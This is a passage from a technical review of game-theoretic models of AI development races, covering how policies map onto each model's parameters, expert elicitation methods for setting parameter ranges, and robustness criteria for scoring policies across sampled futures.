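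The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give the firms the same value from a race starting at the threshold. Their pacing equilibrium exists if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). For g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, this minimum is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 per cent a year.

At a discount rate of 6 per cent, pacing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 years of current profits. Racing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.04 + hazard), which is 33 years of profits at an annual hazard of 1 per cent, 25 at 2 per cent and 20 at 3 per cent. A steady hazard of 2 per cent a year adds up to an 18 per cent chance of disaster over a decade, and firms that care only about profit would race at any risk below that. The economists assume that firms ignore everyone else's losses, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did not.

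A second cutoff lies at (1 − g)α, which is 5 per cent a year if α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. Between 2 and 5 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 5 per cent, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going. A large enough danger can therefore end the race in this model, whereas in the game by Abraham and colleagues mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at any level of danger.

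Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep their newest systems private until they deploy them, so that a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the values above and a constant hazard of 2.5 per cent, mutual pacing survives only if the rival can respond within about 4.3 years. At 2.1 per cent, the limit is about ten months. Openness helps in this model because it lets a rival respond sooner. It hurts in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where nobody can make an agreement or respond to a breach of one.

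The safety threshold moves at the same speed whatever the firms do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead treats safety as a stock of knowledge that builds up over time. Several laboratories each choose a share of computing power for research that makes their AI more capable. The danger comes partly from having a powerful system in use, which adds risk every month, and partly from training each stronger system. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A slower race gives this knowledge more time to grow but also adds months of exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe more likely if the effect of the extra exposure is larger than that of the extra knowledge.

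Gan's main example covers a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces the assumed speed. The model still works in those cases if competition keeps its original strength, and the race is then even faster. Dropping those cases as errors would remove some of the most dangerous futures from the ensemble.

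### Risk compensation and imitation

Better safety technology does not always make a race safer. Robert Trager and four colleagues study this problem with their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation has turned into a web app. For each level of safety, the model gives the highest performance a company can reach. Users set the parameters for two scenarios and compare the results on graphs.

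Suppose a system carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a breakthrough cuts that to 10 per cent. A company could keep the same system and benefit from the lower risk. It could also build a more powerful system with a risk of 18 per cent and beat its competitors. Economists call the second choice risk compensation, and in a race it can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

The effect of a safety improvement depends on how careful companies already were. Reckless companies may already be at a performance boundary, where more performance is too expensive whatever risk they accept. In that case they can't trade the extra safety for performance, so the risk falls. Fairly careful companies can still increase performance, and only a large improvement is sure to make them safer overall. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement increases the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation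 considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

In all these models, competitors calculate their best choice. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory instead. Companies in a large population copy strategies that have worked well for others, and occasionally make mistakes or experiment. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then repeat its rival's last move. Unsafe companies work s times as fast as safe ones (s is speed here), but face a probability p of a disaster that destroys their own gains. In any round, inspectors may also catch an unsafe company, which then loses that round's benefit.

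If the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two unsafe companies share the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Companies as a group therefore do better by being safe if s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But copying leads them to safety only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, three halves in total, while a safe company wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

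At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, every company would be better off if all developed safely, but imitation spreads unsafe behaviour. Below 33 per cent, the companies are better off developing unsafely, and Han and colleagues warn against regulating this too heavily. That advice makes sense only because a disaster in their model harms no one but the company that caused it.

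In a long race, the benefits from each step matter more than the distant prize, and companies that copy their rival's last move can keep unsafe behaviour down even when inspectors rarely catch anyone. In a short race, this strategy fails because the unsafe company's early lead decides the outcome.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a later two-company version with the same private risk. Two companies that always play safe earn 59 each on average. A company that is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, so mutual safety is stable only if the risk of disaster is at least 51.5 per cent. Mutual recklessness is stable if the risk is at most 92.1 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both outcomes are stable, so the companies face a coordination game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends this version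 to more than two companies. Its races last at least five rounds and then have a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

### How different the models really are

The table compares the structure of the six main models.

| Model | Players | Choices | Information | Who suffers a disaster | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | A level of safety, once | Nobody's capability, one's own, or everyone's | Everyone | One level of risk for each set of values |
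| Abraham and colleagues | Two identical countries | Baseline or accelerated, once or every round | All payoffs and odds | Both countries | Racing is always stable in the one-round game; restraint is stable if c is high enough |
| Roussel and colleagues | A frontrunner and a laggard | Race or pause, once | All payoffs and the size of the lead | Both countries | Four worlds, one with a single racer |
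| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Speed, at every moment | The rival's progress, at once or after a delay | Both firms | Only racing, either racing or pacing, or only pacing, as the hazard rises |
| Safety-performance tradeoff | Competing companies | How much risk to accept for performance | Safety breakthroughs, which everyone learns of | The company and possibly others | Companies may offset safety gains |
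| Han and colleagues | A population of companies | Safe, unsafe or conditional | The rival's last move | Only the unsafe company | The behaviour that imitation makes most common |

The models in the six rows are related, so agreement among them counts for less than agreement among independent models would. Roussel and colleagues draw on both Armstrong's model and the RAND game. Abraham, Han, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh all cite Armstrong's model too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who all worked on the safety-performance model, also wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a draft on races between states in which they again assume that competitors trade safety for performance and again find risk compensation.

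Almost all the models assume that a competitor can gain speed or performance by giving up safety. If careful developers turned out to be faster, those models would all be misleading. Abraham and colleagues mention that this could happen if haste caused small accidents and a public backlash that stalled the hasty country. Adding a model of that possibility would widen the ensemble more than adding another model of cutting corners.

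### Entering one policy in every model

With several models, the XLRM formula m = R(x, l) becomes, for model k,

m = gₖ(Rₖ(xₖ, tₖ(l))).

The function tₖ translates the policy into changes in model k's parameters, and gₖ converts the model's output into measures that all the models share. A future now consists of a model and a set of values for its parameters. Analysts have to write both translations by hand. A possible version of tₖ for seven levers looks like this.

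| Lever | Armstrong and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on the rival | No match: all teams draw from one range | No match: identical countries | Larger lead, Δ | Larger starting lead, but the same top speed | No match: the same speeds for all |
| Outside inspection | More knowledge of capabilities | Retaliation becomes possible in the repeated game | No match | Shorter delay before the rival sees progress | Higher chance of catching unsafe work |
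| Safety research | Higher µ, if corner-cutting gains less | Lower c | Lower risk from racing | Higher g | Lower risk of disaster |
| Sharing AI's benefits | Lower e | Smaller gap between A and B | Lower W | Lower β or lower α | Smaller prize for the winner |
| Preparing for accidents | Higher e, since a milder disaster makes winning matter more | Lower c | Lower C | No match: a disaster ends all profits | No match: a disaster takes everything |
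| Threats of sabotage | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Moratorium | No match | No match | Both pause, but one still wins | Both firms at speed 0 | No match |

In the safety-performance model, safety research shifts the tradeoff itself, so that each level of performance carries less risk.

The gaps in the table are also findings. Three of these five models cannot represent export controls, because their competitors start out alike. None of the five can represent threats of sabotage, so an analyst who wanted to test them would have to start from a game like Root's. For each gap, the analyst can extend the model, leave it out when testing that policy, or look for another one. Running the model unchanged and recording "no effect" would be a mistake, because the policy would then look harmless and would count as a success in the ensemble wherever the original race went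 well.

A filled cell in the table can also mislead when its one entry covers two opposing effects. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, better preparation for accidents might cut c from 3 to 1. That would reduce the harm from each accident but also turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. A reader who saw only "lower c" in the table might think the change was purely beneficial.

Sharing benefits is harder still to translate. The obvious way to represent it in Fudenberg and Koh's model is to lower β, so that a rival's progress takes less from a firm's profits. But a lower β raises α − β, the growth that firms give up when they pace. Cutting β from 0.06 to 0.03 raises the hazard needed for pacing from 2 to 3.5 per cent a year, so sharing seems to encourage racing. If the agreement instead taxed each firm's gains from its own progress, cutting α from 0.10 to 0.08 and leaving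 β at 0.06, the hazard needed would fall from 2 to 1 per cent a year. The analyst should run both versions, since each is a fair reading of "sharing".

The models' outputs need the same care because they measure different things. Fudenberg and Koh's hazard is a rate per year, which converts to a probability over t years as 1 − exp(−hazard × t). The one-round models have no calendar, so they cannot be used to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2040 without an assumed date for the arrival of AGI. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, c already combines the chance of a disaster with its size. A c of 3 could mean a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 or a 50 per cent chance of losing 6, and the game has the same equilibrium in both cases even though the risk of catastrophe differs. In the model by Han and colleagues, a disaster destroys one company's gains, so an analyst who wants to count it as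 a national or global catastrophe has to specify how often the damage would spread that far.

Some models also have two equilibria for the same parameter values. The analyst should record both results and treat the choice between them as another uncertainty, because picking the better one would assume that the countries had already solved their coordination problem.

Export controls in the Leuven model illustrate these steps. Suppose the two countries are level, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3, and the controls give the United States a lead of 0.2. The countries start in the Trust world, where the chance of catastrophe is zero if both pause and 15 per cent if both race. The controls move them into Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard wins 38 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe is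 about 6 per cent. The entry for this future is "0 or 15 per cent without controls, 6 per cent with them", and whether the controls reduce the risk depends on which equilibrium the countries would otherwise have reached. The entry for the game by Abraham and colleagues stays blank until someone builds a version in which the two countries differ.

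## Bounding the parameters with expert judgement

Nobody has measured how much harm a rushed AI programme would do, or how much sooner it would finish than a careful one. Analysts who run race models still have to choose ranges for these quantities, and they usually rely on experts' opinions. Expert elicitation means collecting those opinions by a fixed procedure designed to reduce known biases.

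The precision needed from experts depends on where the model's result changes. In the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues, with the payoffs used earlier, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from haste, c, exceeds 2.4. If experts agree that c lies between 3 and 5, the countries are in a coordination game, and a more exact estimate would not change that. If the experts can only say that c lies between 1 and 5, both games remain possible.

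### Finding the thresholds first

Elicitation takes a lot of experts' time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study with nine cybersecurity experts. One model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors, and the experts had to judge each factor at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, with a range and written reasons for each, and go through at least two rounds of questions. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

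Analysts can save much of this effort by first running the models over very wide ranges and noting where the results switch. They then need to ask experts only about quantities that could cross one of these thresholds.

Algebra can shorten the list further. The threshold of 2.4 came from (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x, the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, was 0.2 and A − B, the gap between first and second place, was 8. If x could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.2, and a range of 3 to 5 for c would no longer guarantee that c exceeds it. But x cannot be below zero, so the threshold cannot exceed half the gap, which is 4 here. Analysts can therefore first ask experts whether a rushed programme would do harm worth at least half the gap, and they can skip estimating x if the experts agree that it would.

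In the Leuven model by Roussel and colleagues, W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of catastrophe. The ratio W/(1 + C) is the highest chance of catastrophe that a government would accept to win the race rather than lose it safely. Only this ratio affects the countries' choices, so experts can answer one question about it instead of separate questions about W and C.

| Quantity | Where the result switches | Question to ask |
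|---|---|---|
| Winner's advantage and cost of catastrophe | At 10% and 39% in the Leuven model, for level countries and σ = 0.1 | What is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept to win rather than lose safely? |
| Speed gained by haste | At an 87.5% chance of winning in the two-country game, if c = 3 | How often would a country that neglects safety beat an equal rival that does not? |
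| Hazard rate | At 2% and 5% a year in Fudenberg and Koh's example | If both firms race beyond what safety research can support, what is the yearly chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good? |

The first question in the table is about values, so expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to answer it for a country. Analysts should put it to officials and the people who would bear the loss. In the Leuven model, a government that would accept at most a 5 per cent chance of that loss would pause even if its rival raced. If both governments would accept 20 per cent, they could end up either racing or pausing.

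### Three protocols

ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for healthcare, describes five common procedures. One is a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously several times and see one another's answers between rounds. Three of the others are especially useful for race models.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts test the experts before using their answers. The analysts mix the target questions with about ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn. In a World Health Organization study of food poisoning, one seed question was about an infection rate that a European agency had not yet published. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

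These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, the truth should fall into the bands 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The calibration score measures how far an expert's actual shares, s, depart from these expected shares, p. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the score. A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with an even spread over all plausible values.

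An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration dominates the product because calibration scores within a panel often vary by a factor of 10,000 or more, so experts can't make up for wrong answers by giving narrow ranges. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) relies more on discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate. The group sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to give in to the group.

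In the four steps of an IDEA question about a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies inside the range. Asking for the extremes first reduces overconfidence. The analyst then rescales every expert's range to the same level of confidence. If an expert gives 2 to 5 with a best guess of 3 and is 60 per cent confident, the 90 per cent range extends one and a half times as far from the best guess on each side, from 1.5 to 6.

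*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using the IDEA protocol to estimate every parameter of an AI risk model and keeping the same experts throughout, because many of the estimates depend on one another. Hemming and co-authors show how to add Cooke's seed questions and weights to IDEA.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements, which a facilitator plots for the group to discuss. The group then agrees on a single distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. This suits a decision that needs one input, but it suits deep uncertainty less well because a single distribution can hide an even split in the group over which of the two games applies. An analyst who uses SHELF for a race model should keep the private judgements and run the model with those too.

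### Performance weights and equal weights

In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate c for the two-country game. Expert A's ranges miss the truth twice, once on each side, and the other eight answers fall four on each side of the median. The formula gives 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.89) = 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83 per cent of the time, so A's calibration score is 0.83. B's and C's misses are also split equally between the two sides.

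| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Calibration | Information | Performance weight | Range for c (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 85% | 3 to 5 (4) |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 15% | 3 to 4.5 (3.5) |
| C | 6 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 to 2 (1.5) |

The cutoff here is 0.05, so C gets no weight. B missed four times, where a calibrated expert would miss about once, but B keeps some weight because ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

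Weighting the experts by performance gives a combined 90 per cent range for c of 3.0 to 5.0 and about a 4 per cent chance that c is below 2.4. Weighting them equally gives a range of 1.1 to 4.9 and a 34 per cent chance. The weights therefore determine whether the elicitation is enough to identify which game the countries are playing.

One shortcut is to average the ends of the experts' ranges, which here gives 2.3 to 3.8. That is much narrower than either combined range, although the experts disagree sharply. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this a common and "rather severe" mistake. In one of their cases, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. Combining their full distributions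 gave a median close to 200.

The evidence generally favours performance weights. Cooke and his co-authors examined 49 studies with 530 experts, using most of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the studies. They were slightly less well calibrated but considerably more informative. About three-quarters of the individual experts failed a standard calibration test at the 5 per cent level.

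To check whether some experts are really better than others, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration would have beaten 95 per cent of the shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke invented the method, so he has an interest in the result, but his data are public.

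Performance weights have a weaker record when the procedure is rushed. The food-poisoning study had 72 experts, who worked remotely in five languages and had never done this kind of exercise. Only four passed the calibration test (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*). Performance weights beat equal weights in 69 per cent of the panels, compared with 97 per cent in earlier studies using the same kind of comparison. The experts with the narrowest ranges tended to be the worst calibrated, which is a good reason not to weight people by their own confidence.

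### How reliable are experts on AI?

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. On average, they gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures. This figure looks ready for use in a race model.

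That is a hazard of about 3.6 per cent a year if spread evenly over five years. This rate falls between the two thresholds in Fudenberg and Koh's example, so either racing or pacing could last.

A different survey leads to a different equilibrium. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a 5 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is about 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate, only racing is an equilibrium in the same example.

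Much of this gap comes from the surveys' different definitions of catastrophe. For Saeri and colleagues, a loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, whereas the institute's question requires roughly 800 million deaths. The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which permanently ends both firms' profits, matches neither definition. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. An analyst who took a hazard rate from either survey would be letting that survey's definition of catastrophe determine the model's equilibrium.

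Experts also have trouble predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, most of the 46 biology and biosecurity experts expected AI to match a team of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025.

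Experts in the same study estimated the risk if AI reached this level. Under that condition, the median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. A conditional estimate can still be useful when the expert is wrong about when AI will reach that level. For a race model, analysts can elicit the hazard at several levels of capability and vary the speed of progress separately. The speed matters a good deal, since the median expert in the 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

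Experts and superforecasters have disagreed most about the worst outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent. A later project brought together 22 people from opposite sides of this argument. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and that long discussion moved neither group much.

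For smaller disasters, the difference between experts and superforecasters shrinks and even reverses. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

Some researchers hope to replace part of the panel with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate such simulated panels and mentions earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed moderately with people's but leaned positive. Simulated panels would answer 50 questions with little effort, but their answers about catastrophe would be no easier to check than the experts'.

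### How a survey became a 15 per cent risk

Roussel and colleagues call their estimate of a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe "empirically grounded". A footnote cites two surveys but does not show how to get 15 per cent from them.

The first is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers with a 15 per cent response rate. Depending on the question's wording, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, and the average was between 14 and 19 per cent. According to the footnote, extinction has a median of around 5 per cent but broader catastrophes are much more likely, because 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave them at least a 10 per cent chance. But those shares come from the questions about extinction-level outcomes, so they show how opinion on that risk varies and are not evidence about milder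 catastrophes.

For the second survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The footnote takes its 31 per cent risk of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes from this survey, but that category is much broader than losing control of a superintelligence.

Fifteen per cent is close to the averages in the first survey, so it is a reasonable value to try. But the researchers in that survey estimated the overall risk from AI, including futures in which countries slow down, while the model requires the risk given that a country races and wins. If someone puts the overall risk at 15 per cent and thinks there is an even chance of a race and no danger without one, their conditional risk is 30 per cent.

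In the model, 0.15 also sets how much speed a country gains by racing, but nobody in either survey answered a question about speed. The next table separates the two uses of 0.15 for level countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, with the survey's lower median of 5 per cent as the alternative value.

| Risk if a racing country wins | Speed gain | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above | Result at C = 6 |
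|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.9 | 5.2 | Both pause |
| 5% | 0.15 | 6.8 | 32 | Both race |

In the published model, cutting the risk to 5 per cent also cuts the speed gain, and at C = 6 both countries pause. If the speed gain stays at 0.15, the same cut in risk makes both countries race. An analyst using this model should separate the two parameters and ask engineers about speed, which is easier to estimate than the chance of catastrophe.

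### Seed questions that do not resemble the target

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which uses the method, describes seed questions as closely related to the quantities of interest. Critics can fairly object that no seed question resembles the harm from losing control of a superintelligence.

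The objection is weaker for some parameters than for others. Analysts could test judgements about speed within months by asking experts how long a company's next round of safety testing will delay a release, or how well a new model will score on a benchmark. For the hazard rate, they could ask about the number of serious AI incidents next year, although small failures may be a poor guide to large ones. For the winner's advantage, they have only historical comparisons, such as the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, whose outcomes experts already know.

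The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament supports the objection in the case of catastrophe itself. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's median estimate of extinction risk from AI, although the two estimates differed by a factor of eight. Seed questions of this kind would not have settled the disagreement.

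A robust analysis uses experts' answers only to set the range of values to run. It doesn't need their probabilities, and an expert doesn't have to know whether c is 3.7 or 4.1. This makes elicitation easier to defend, but experts' ranges are usually too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 60 per cent of the time has to be about twice as wide to contain it 90 per cent of the time. Doubling a range of 3 to 5 around its middle gives 2 to 6, which extends below 2.4.

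A range of 3 to 5 therefore identifies the game only if the experts are fairly well calibrated, which is hard to check without good seed questions. A range of 10 to 20 would identify it even if the range should have been two and a half times as wide. For every threshold, analysts can calculate how much wider the range could be before it crosses the threshold, and report this margin with the range. If the margin is small, they should test the policies on both sides of the threshold, as they would if the experts had openly disagreed.

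## Running the models and scoring the policies

Most race models are short formulas, so they are easy to run once analysts have a set of models and a range for each parameter. Judging a policy from thousands of scores is harder, because reasonable methods can lead analysts to favour different policies based on the same results.

### Sampling the futures

The simplest design is a full grid, in which analysts pick a few values for each parameter and run every combination. With five values per parameter, four parameters give 625 futures, but ten give almost 10 million.

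A Latin hypercube covers the same ranges with far fewer runs. To get N futures, the analyst divides each parameter's range into N equal bands, draws one value from each band, and matches the values across parameters at random. If only one or two parameters matter, a Latin hypercube of 625 futures includes 625 values of each, whereas the grid of 625 includes only five.

A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fill the gaps between earlier ones. With one parameter, it starts near the middle of the range, then moves to the quarters and then to the eighths. Analysts can add more points and keep the even spread, which they can't do with an ordinary Latin hypercube.

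The next table shows a Latin hypercube sample of four futures for the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues. The harm from haste, c, ranges from 1 to 5, and the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, x, ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. The prizes stay at 10 and 2. The analyst also samples the rival's choice, so the rival does not react to the policy.

| Future | c | x | Rival's choice | Payoff from baseline | Payoff from accelerating |
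|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.22 | Baseline | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.12 | Accelerated | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.28 | Accelerated | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.17 | Baseline | 6.0 | 4.2 |

A full results table looks much the same, with thousands of rows, a column for the model's name, and a column for each combination of policy and measure. Two free Python libraries, EMA Workbench and Rhodium, can draw the samples, run the models and store the results. Both work with models written in Python or built in Excel.

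The number of runs needed depends on what the analyst wants to know. If a policy fails in 20 per cent of futures, 100 random runs estimate that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 1,000 runs with one of 1.3 points. Finding the worst case takes more runs. If a disastrous combination fills a thousandth of the parameter space, 1,000 random runs will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 runs less than 1 per cent of the time. Analysts can check whether they have done enough runs by doubling the number and seeing whether the ranking of the policies changes.

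The way the analyst spreads the sampled values affects the results, however many runs there are. With x at 0.2, the two-country game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4. If c is spread evenly from 1 to 5, 35 per cent of futures are prisoner's dilemmas. If it is spread evenly by ratio, with as many futures between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, the share is 54 per cent. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* that RDM relies on "scenario neutrality", the assumption that a wide and uniform sample does not affect which policies look robust, and that several researchers have shown this may not hold. In a multi-model ensemble, the number of runs given to each model has a similar effect, so analysts should report each model's results separately as well as together.

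### Six criteria and one table of scores

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and, for simplicity, cover a single measure. Unilateral restraint means holding back no matter what the rival does, and conditional restraint means holding back as long as the rival visibly does the same.

| Policy | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Laggard races while leader pauses | Rival's progress hidden |
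|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60 | 35 | 70 | 40 |
| Unilateral restraint | 25 | 95 | 30 | 60 |
| Conditional restraint | 45 | 70 | 45 | 34 |

Let S(l, f) be the score of policy l in future f, and let best(f) be the highest score any policy gets in f. The next table applies six criteria to these scores. Lower numbers are better for regret, and higher numbers are better for the rest.

| Criterion | Formula for policy l | Accelerate | Unilateral restraint | Conditional restraint |
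|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest S(l, f) | 35 | 25 | 34 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | α × lowest S(l, f) + (1 − α) × highest S(l, f) | 52.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Minimax regret | Highest value of best(f) − S(l, f) | 60 | 40 | 26 |
| Equal-weight mean | Sum of S(l, f) ÷ number of futures | 51.25 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Satisficing share, minimum 45 | Futures with S(l, f) ≥ 45 ÷ number of futures | 50% | 50% | 75% |
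| Info-gap horizon, minimum 45 | Distance from the best-guess future to the nearest f with S(l, f) < 45 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Acceleration wins under maximin by only one point, 35 to 34, which is a weak justification for an arms race. If conditional restraint scored two points more when the rival hides its progress, it would win under both maximin and minimax regret.

Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each policy's worst and best scores, where α is the weight on the worst. The table uses α = 0.5, the default in the *rapid.robustness.metrics* package, which implements the common criteria. Acceleration scores highest if α is above about 0.71, and unilateral restraint scores highest below that. Conditional restraint cannot score highest at any α, because its worst score is lower than acceleration's and its best is the same.

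Conditional restraint ranks first under minimax regret because it never scores more than 26 points below the best policy for a given future, although it is not the best policy in any of the four. The regrets are calculated as if the policy had no effect on the rival's behaviour, but a real rival might respond to it.

Unilateral restraint has the highest mean, largely because it scores 95 in the coordination game. But the mean depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. Suppose she splits the laggard's race into two futures with the same scores, one in which the laggard steals models and one in which it makes its own chips. Acceleration's mean then rises to 55 and unilateral restraint's falls to 48. The split doesn't change the results of maximin or minimax regret, because they depend only on extreme values.

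The satisficing share depends on the minimum, as the next table shows.

| Minimum score | Accelerate | Unilateral restraint | Conditional restraint | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 75% | 100% | Tie |
| 35 | 100% | 50% | 75% | Accelerate |
| 40 | 75% | 50% | 75% | Tie |
| 45 | 50% | 50% | 75% | Conditional restraint |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 25% | Tie |
| 80 | 0% | 25% | 0% | Unilateral restraint |

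Running the models on thousands of futures would break most of the ties, but the top-scoring policy could still depend on where the minimum is set. Officials should therefore set the minimum before they see the results, and analysts should also show the results for a higher and a lower minimum.

The info-gap horizon, from a theory by Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how far the world can depart from a best guess before a policy fails. The figures above use the prisoner's dilemma as the best guess and place the other futures one, two and three steps away, in the order of the columns. If the best guess is instead the future with hidden progress, and the steps run the other way, conditional restraint's horizon falls from 3 to 0 and unilateral restraint wins with a horizon of 1. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, consider the method unsuitable for deep uncertainty because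 it tests a policy only around an expected future. The method also assumes that all the uncertain factors drift away from the best guess at the same rate.

### How often the criteria disagree in practice

McPhail and colleagues compared ten criteria in three water studies: water supply for Adelaide (125 futures), the operation of Lake Como (28 futures), and flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river (3,000 futures). For each pair of criteria, they counted how often both ranked two plans in the same order.

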